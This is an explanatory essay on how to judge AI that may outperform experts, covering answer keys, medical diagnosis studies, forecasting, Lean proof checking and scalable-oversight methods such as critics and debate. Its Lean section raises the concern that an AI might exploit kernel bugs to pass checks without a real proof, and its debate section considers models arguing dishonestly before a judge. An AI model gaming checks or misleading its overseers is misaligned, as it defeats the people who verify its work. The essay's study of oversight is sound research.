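Reporting results this way guards against false claims that an AI is better, but it does little to support true ones. When five radiologists agree, a sixth with similar training will nearly always agree too, so an AI can hardly do better than tie. Any mistake that all five make stays in the key. The problem is clearest in a set of about 200,000 mammograms that Elangovan and colleagues also analysed. They had no independent doctor to test, so they simulated one by picking at random, for each mammogram, one of the labels that had produced the key. Where the original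 doctors had agreed, the simulated doctor was bound to score 100%.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Experts can write an answer key that is more accurate than their own unaided judgement if they have more evidence than the test-takers. The *Science* study mentioned near the start, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), used this approach. Two physicians and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, received the records of 76 emergency patients, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. A list counted as right if it included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

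| | On arrival (triage) | After the emergency doctor's examination | On admission to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First physician | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second physician | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two specialists in internal medicine, both co-authors, wrote the answer key. They separately read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis, then settled any differences in person. They therefore knew the results of tests done after the patient arrived. Medical Brief describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. Doctors thought the blood thinners were failing, but the AI noticed a history of lupus, which can inflame the lungs, and it proved to be right. Its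 answer would have been marked wrong if the key had been based on the doctors' opinion at the time.

The same two specialists graded the lists without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Software put all the lists into the same format, and a third doctor compared 100 of them with the originals and found one mistake. When asked to guess the source of each list, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The first grader's guesses were correct for 15.2% of lists. If that is a share of all the lists, about nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right, so the blinding was good but not perfect.

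The graders gave the same mark, on a scale from 0 to 5, only 54% of the time. Their kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only marks of 4 and 5 counted as right, so some of these disagreements did not affect whether an answer counted. As long as the graders could not tell whose list they were reading, the rest should have added noise without favouring either side.

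This makes the study reasonably good evidence that o1 made better use of the written record at triage than these two physicians did, but weaker evidence about physicians in general. On arrival, o1 was right for 51 patients and the physicians were right for 42 and 38. By the time patients were admitted, the difference could have been due to chance. The study covers only patients ill enough to be admitted, not those the emergency department sent home. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also points out, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that writing a second opinion is a different task from making decisions in real time or managing a patient.

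The answer key still depended on the doctors who treated the patients, because they chose which tests to order. If the AI correctly suggested a disease that nobody investigated, the record would not show the disease, and the suggestion would count as wrong. This would make the AI's lead look smaller than it was, although it could lower the physicians' scores in the same way.

The paper's largest gap between AI and physicians rests on weaker evidence. On five written cases about what to do next for a patient, a preview version of o1 scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. Experts agreed on the marking scheme, but the new graders marked only the AI's answers. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of graders could account for part of the gap.

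In Zeltzer's study of online urgent-care visits, the graders knew whose work they were judging. Shahriar notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the company that made the AI helped with the grading and that eight of its employees co-authored the study. The graders rated 86% of the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable, compared with 79% of the physicians', a seven-point lead that even a mild preference for the AI could produce.

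The AI and the physician gave different recommendations in 199 of the 461 visits. In 114 of these, the first two graders rated a recommendation at least two steps apart on a four-step scale (optimal and inadequate, for instance), and a third grader then joined them. Shahriar objects that the study does not report whether this review helped the AI or the physicians. The study also left out the 21% of otherwise eligible visits in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation.

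A key can also be contaminated if the experts who write it have seen the AI's answers. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list before they chose, so this figure measures agreement with the AI rather than accuracy.

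### Biopsies, outcomes and forecasts

In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof without an expert. Researchers in other fields have to look for facts that do not depend on the judgement being tested. Shahriar gives the example of coeliac disease, which a biopsy of the small intestine can confirm. A pathologist still has to read the biopsy, but is looking at tissue that neither the doctor nor the AI had seen.

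Biopsies have a weakness as an answer key because only some patients have them. Suppose 50 patients in a group have cancer. A doctor flags 40 of them, and an AI flags 37 of those 40 plus 8 of the 10 the doctor missed, for a total of 45. The results then depend on who gets a biopsy.

| Who has a biopsy | Cancers confirmed | Found by the doctor | Found by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 80% | 90% |
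| Anyone flagged by the doctor or the AI | 48 | 83% | 94% |
| Only patients flagged by the doctor | 40 | 100% | 92.5% |

If the doctor alone decides who has a biopsy, the AI looks worse than the doctor, and the eight extra cancers it finds count as false alarms. Testing everyone either of them flags ranks the two correctly but makes both look better than they are. To correct that, researchers would also have to test some patients neither flagged, which is hard to justify if the test is risky.

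Following patients over time lets researchers check results for people who never had a biopsy, as in the British breast-screening study, which had more than three years of follow-up. But a cancer that began after the scan can then count as a miss. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when an AI warns of a heart attack and a doctor prevents it. And a decision can prevent anyone from observing the outcome, as in the bail cases described earlier.

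Forecasts about public events avoid most of these problems, because the forecast usually doesn't affect whether the event happens. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. No expert has to judge the forecasts, so the near tie between professional forecasters and bots mentioned near the start is unusually good evidence that AI has caught up with experts at a task.

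Resolving enough questions takes time, though. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% every time while another says 80%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, and it would take about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Contests also need questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the distant future. And the comparison may be unfair if the forecasters have different information. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) notes that a stronger model can get a worse Brier score than a weaker one simply because its training data end earlier.

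### Better use of expert panels

Where no such facts exist, researchers have to rely on a panel, but they can at least report how often its members disagree. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three people separately judged each diagnosis and the majority decided. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.90, far higher than in the emergency study. This shows they applied the same standard, but not that their judgements were correct.

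If a panel rechecks its answer key only where the AI disagreed with it, every correction on a yes-or-no question raises the AI's score, while mistakes that the AI shares with the key stay hidden. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the cases where the AI agreed with the key, and the panel would not know which cases were which.

Experts can also judge an AI's claims directly instead of comparing them with what other experts wrote. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 scientific papers, some by the papers' original reviewers and some by AI. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms resembled nothing that a human reviewer had raised. If the human reviews had been the answer key, all of these would have counted as errors, including the good ones. Human verdicts are also an unreliable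 key. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at a major AI conference in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

An AI reviewer using GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining correctness, importance and evidence, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI could make at most five criticisms of each paper and human reviewers averaged almost nine, so the humans may have scored lower because they included more minor points. The method also assumes that experts can recognize a good criticism they did not think of themselves. If they cannot, they will mark it as wrong, as would happen with an answer key based on their own opinions.

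### Asking specialists only to rule answers out

A specialist who cannot give the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements like this to estimate an AI's accuracy.

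Each question has *K* possible answers, each in one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, they can rule out that answer, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong answers because they picked the specialist at random.

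Suppose the AI's accuracy is *A*. It gives a wrong answer in a share 1 − *A* of cases, and each time there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that this is the answer the specialist ruled out. So if *e* is the rate at which the AI gives the ruled-out answer,

*e* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*e*.

With four possible answers, an AI that gives the ruled-out answer 5% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. This is lower than the 95% of the time it avoids the ruled-out answer, because it can avoid that answer by choosing another wrong one.

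Ruling out one answer provides less information than giving the right one, so the method needs more labels. Yin and colleagues show that it needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many for the same precision. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and an AI that is right 20% of the time. Combining the ruled-out answers with the ordinary labels reduces the error.

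The estimate also depends on three assumptions:

- Exactly one of the listed answers is correct.
- The ruled-out answer is a random choice from the wrong ones. If specialists choose which answers to reject, they may pick obviously wrong ones that the AI would never give, and its accuracy will look too high.
- Specialists never rule out the correct answer.

The last assumption matters most when the AI may be better than the specialists. Suppose that 2% of the answers they rule out are correct, and that the AI is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. It would then give the ruled-out answer 6.6% of the time instead of 5%, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 85% to about 80%. The original problem therefore returns on a smaller scale, because the AI loses credit for knowing something the specialist does not. The method helps because specialists have to be right only about their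 own field. But to rule out heart disease, a cardiologist has to know every way it can appear, and an AI might know of one that the cardiologist does not.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, one version estimated the AI's accuracy at 92.7%, almost the same as its score on the full key. On a set of medical abstracts, an estimate from ruled-out answers alone was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. But the researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the existing keys instead of asking specialists, so the results support the mathematics but do not show how often real specialists would be wrong. Showing that an AI is better than experts would also require testing other experts on the same questions.

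### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes show that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The researchers look for questions whose true answers must be related in some way, then check whether the AI's answers are related in the same way. If they are not, at least one answer must be wrong, although the test does not reveal which.

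Researchers tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. As a beginner can see, turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its scores for the two versions of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. Searching for contradictions found up to nine times as many as choosing positions at random. Making the program stronger reduced the failures only slowly, with eight times as much computation cutting them by a factor of between three and seven.

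A relative novice can therefore find errors in a much better system, but only if they produce a contradiction, so consistent errors will pass. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often AI is consistently wrong by giving GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question, for example by rewording it or reordering the options, and compared the answers.

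| | Number of results | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent answers | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent answers | 2,378 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency was a useful warning, since the less consistent answers were wrong almost six times as often. But most answers were consistent, so they still accounted for 60% of all errors. In more than three quarters of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Comparing the two models would not have solved the problem either, because both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they had in common, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent.

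Consistency can still help rank models before anyone knows the answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that models whose forecasts contradicted each other less tended to have better Brier scores once the events were decided, partly because better models are better at both. But a model that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance would pass the check that the two add up to 100%, even though its forecasts would be useless. Zhang and colleagues recommend first measuring how many of a model's consistent answers are wrong on a small sample, which also needs an answer key.

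## Answers that can be checked without matching the system's skill

Some answers need no answer key because anyone can test them directly. To find the prime factors of 8,633 by hand, a person might divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would reach the first factor, 89, on the 24th try. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 150-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody could recover them from their product by trying one divisor after another.

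A relative novice can therefore check some tasks well, depending largely on the kind of claim. A claim that something exists, such as a pair of factors, can come with an example to test, but no single example can show that nothing of the kind exists. For instance, no single multiplication would confirm that 8,641 is prime, because the claim rules out every pair of factors.

### Three results from 2026

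The easiest of three recent results to check concerns ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. Its elliptic curves depend on "seeds", strings of digits that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the clock, and that the best earlier explanation was that an agency employee had made them by scrambling a joke about deserving a raise.

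In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking this with a new program that repeats the procedure. The program starts the generator from a given second, takes 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and moves on to the next 20 if the resulting curve breaks the standard's rules. When the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the standard's curves.

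This could hardly be luck. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible seeds. Someone who tested the first 10,000 candidates for each second in a two-year period would cover about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> seeds. The chance of hitting a particular seed by accident would be less than 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

Valsorda could not explain why about half of the valid candidates were never published, but that doesn't weaken the match. Judging what the match means for security takes more knowledge than checking it. Cryptographers had described a way to hide a weakness in the curves, but it needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Valsorda calculates that freely choosing any second in 1997–98, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have given the agency barely 30 bits.

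The second result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model called Claude Fable helped to find. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can always be reversed. The counterexample is

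*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* ).

A checker has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and that different inputs give the same output, so that nobody could work backwards from it. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the output is

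(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The determinant takes longer by hand, but *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short program that calculates it. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Tao thought a brute-force search for the map was highly unlikely to succeed, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel and a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He also worked out a longer explanation of where the map comes from. He still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step, but the conjecture can be confirmed false without one.

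The unit distance disproof was much harder to check. Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI's model showed that for some fixed ε above zero, arbitrarily large sets have at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs. No single set of points could disprove the conjecture, because it is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the disproof in which ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, far too small to notice in a drawing.

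The checkers instead had to follow an argument that uses number fields, which extend the fractions with solutions to equations such as *x*² = −1. Each field provides a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the proof projects part of this grid onto a plane. The checkers had to confirm that different grid points land on different points in the plane, that enough pairs end up exactly one unit apart, and that there is an infinite sequence of suitable fields.

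The last step of the proof relies on an older theorem that a certain kind of group is infinite if it has at most *d*²/4 relations, where *d* is its number of generators. In an example from Alon and colleagues, the group has five generators and at most six relations, and 6 is less than 5²/4 = 6.25. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the theorem applies to this group and why the proof needs it.

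OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* announced that outside mathematicians had checked the proof, and nine signed the paper of remarks. Their knowledge of the relevant mathematics varied. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI had asked another, Daniel Litt, to check it because he knew some of the theory it used. The group also simplified the proof, which tests whether people have understood it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert saw the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. This makes it harder to judge how the model found the proof, but doesn't prevent experts from checking whether the published proof is right.

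### Letting a program check every step

Formal proof lets people check a mathematical argument without following it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which are the same whether a student or an AI wrote the proof.

Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, which is the article's guess, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours to write this way, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

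The unit distance disproof now has a formal version too, a 14,831-line proof reported in *Beyond the Library* (2026). It assumes two earlier theorems without proving them, and the researchers compared the wording of both with the original publications by hand. The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from those theorems, but not that the researchers copied them correctly.

The statement of the main theorem needs the same care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because Lean would never accept a proof of the statement.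 A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the statement covered only cases where *a* is larger than *c*, it would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December 2026. In three dimensions, a rotation leaves its axis in place. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space likewise maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. The paper is only five pages long, and Antipov (2026) reported on 3 December, in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, that the proof had passed its machine check.

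The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have both lengths and angles. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which need only have lengths. If the formal statement had used the wrong kind of space, a valid proof might have established nothing new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced the definitions in the statement and confirmed that they describe a Hilbert space. The audit also rebuilt the proof from Anthropic's code, ran it through three checkers, and found no use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reader who knows what a Hilbert space is can check the definitions without understanding how the operator in the counterexample works.

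Definitions can be hard to inspect. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the more exotic groups. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. The proof is reasonable evidence against a random mistake in the list of groups, which would probably make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

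### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof discovered with Claude. It came with a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code was 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

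Mathematicians and programmers who work on Lean certified the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

1. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it there.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
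3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement, and found that they were identical.
4. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The first check required expertise, but experts had done it before the proof existed and without seeing Claude's answer. The other three required computing power and care. Nobody had to understand the proof, and the communities say in their statement that they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

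The fourth check guarded against bugs in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, but the concern led to con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

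De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that a compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong. Its developers therefore made a second version in another language, since the same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers. The checking is also somewhat circular, because Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. The checkers from other programmers are valuable for this reason.

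### Tests, specifications and maintainers

Formal proofs can also show that software is correct. *Lean* (2026), a talk by de Moura, who created the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input.

Tests alone cannot establish that. If a fault affects a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

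(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1,000 random tests, a fault that affects one input in 1,000 goes undetected 37% of the time, and one that affects one input in a million goes undetected 99.9% of the time. Programmers improve these odds by testing the inputs most likely to cause trouble. But the earlier examples of developers who took passing tests as proof of correct code show how easily people forget about the inputs nobody tried.

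A proof covers every input, but only for the properties in the specification. Suppose a specification for compression software requires that decompressing a file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would meet this requirement without compressing anything. A better specification would also require smaller files, but it might still omit speed, memory use or whether other programs can open the result.

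Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, check for things the tests and specification leave out, such as whether a change solves the right problem, fits the rest of the design and will be easy for someone else to alter later. Even when code passes every test, they may reject it because it duplicates something the project already has or adds a feature they don't want to support for years.

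Lean code provides one measure of how often a technical check falls short of what people want from it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw this code compile without errors would learn nothing about whether the main result is right. The share of ordinary software that passes its tests but fails to do what its users need could be higher or lower.

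The same release shows how AI can overload reviewers. A month later, nobody had run the full set of checks on many of the papers, although the Xena blog's author saw no reason to expect them to fail. Even running the checks can be hard. Anthropic asked this author to look at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author first isolated the code from the rest of the machine, because code written by an AI could in theory delete files. The 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of an ordinary computer, so compiling them took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

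More computers can solve that problem, because the kernel does the checking. A kernel can't check whether a program is sensibly designed, so reviewers of ordinary software still have to read much of it themselves. An AI that writes code faster therefore mostly adds to the backlog of code waiting for review, unless it also makes each change easier to review.

### Checking parts of an answer

Medical and legal advice can seldom be proved correct, but a program can often check parts of it. In the myasthenia case described earlier, a simple search of the patient's file would have exposed the invented test results. A program can also confirm that a court case cited in a legal argument exists and that a quotation from it is accurate. These checks catch invented evidence, but not a real test result that points to the wrong disease or a real case that has little to do with the client's problem.

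Some answers also take a long time to test. A forecast for next week can be checked once the week is over, but the effects of advice on pensions may take decades to appear. Even then, people can disagree about whether the advice was good, because nobody can observe what a different policy would have done.

| Task | What a program can check | What still takes expertise | How long an answer takes to test |
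|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every step, once the proof is in formal language | Whether the statement and definitions match the question | Seconds for some counterexamples; about a day for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Code | Behaviour on chosen inputs, or properties in a specification | Whether the tests and specification cover what users need, and whether the design is sound | Seconds to hours for tests; months or years for flaws in design |
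| Forecast | Whether probabilities contradict each other, and the score once the outcome is known | Writing a clear question and judging the reasoning beforehand | Days to decades, depending on the event |
| Diagnosis | Whether the findings it cites are in the patient's record | Which findings matter, what is missing and which further test would help | Hours or days for many tests; years for some outcomes |
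| Legal or policy advice | Whether cited laws and cases exist and quotations are accurate | Whether they apply, and what the client or the public wants | Minutes for citations; months or years for a ruling or a policy's effects, which people may still dispute |

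## Using AI critics, debate and task splitting to help human judges

A program can confirm that a test result is in a patient's record, but someone still has to interpret it. If an AI does this and is better at diagnosis than the doctor, more AI might help the doctor judge its answer. One model can criticize the answer, two models can debate it, or a model can split the question into parts the doctor can assess. All three are methods of scalable oversight, in which people supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

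### Testing on people who know less than the AI

Researchers can test these methods only where somebody knows the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which the AI's knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts answer questions with the AI's help, and the experts then grade the answers. A method succeeds if the non-experts do better with it than either they or the AI would alone.

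In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable language model about exam questions and long texts, and used existing answer keys instead of experts to check the answers. People using the model did much better than either they or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* reports a less encouraging reanalysis of the same data. On the factual exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

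A person who answers the questions they know and uses the AI's answers for the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone judging the AI's answers. If a person knows 20% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the others, they score 60%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, they would score 20% + 80% × 75%, or 80%. The gain depends on the person knowing answers that the AI gets wrong, so if the AI's 75% already included everything the person knew, the same strategy would score only 75%.

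*Confirmation bias* therefore used questions that few participants could answer, on medicine, law and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with a model that was right about three of them. They scored 55% before the discussion and 71% after it, less than the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall.

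In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they did so by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. In another 20, the model had changed to the right answer during the chat.

Sandwiching becomes harder once no expert knows more than the AI, because the experts' answers are then an unreliable standard for grading the AI's. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training data ended. These problems could test an AI that outperforms individual experts, but only on questions that people eventually settled.

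Many researchers instead use a weaker AI model as the judge, on tasks where a program can check the answers. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person because it may share the stronger model's mistakes and find different things persuasive.

### A critic that points out flaws

A critic model receives a question and a proposed answer, and either agrees with the answer or describes what is wrong with it. The judge reads the answer and the critic's response, then accepts or rejects the answer. This method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. If a critic gives an input that makes a program crash, for example, the judge only has to run the program on that input.

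The critic can miss real flaws and invent false ones. Suppose it objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Over 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would raise 40 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would raise 8 correct objections and 99 mistaken ones. A judge who accepted every objection would reject far more right answers than wrong ones, so the judge still needs enough knowledge to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

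*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge. A model answered programming problems or puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and defended its answers. A second copy of the model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognizing right answers and another for wrong ones. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

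| Author and critic / judge | Task | Change in score with critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
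| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the criticism instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

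Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read two rounds of argument reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge is valuable mainly when nobody can be sure the critic is honest, but Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win or tell them to mislead.

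A critic may also make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, particularly if both are copies of the same model. A critic from another company might make different mistakes, but the overlap that Shi and colleagues found between two models' errors suggests that many would be the same. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. Whether critics can keep up as models improve therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

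### Two models debating before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question. They take turns or write at the same time, and each can respond to what the other has written. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers can use the verdict as the answer, or as a reward to train the models to argue better.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If an opposing model points to the false step, the judge has to check only that step.

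A mathematical result supports this hope. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some fixed power of the question's size, debate can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These probably include many problems that a judge could neither solve nor check alone. But the paper argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest of them, so a theory of debate should start from what an AI can learn.

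The result also assumes that the judge checks each step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would miss a false claim and how often the person does the check wrongly, and both rates have to be measured for each use. The opponent may also detect that a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different form of debate in 2025 to reduce this risk.

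Two sets of experiments from 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues asked questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The advantage shrank when the judge could see the text, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting useful passages. Kenton and colleagues used weak models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, and found smaller gains.

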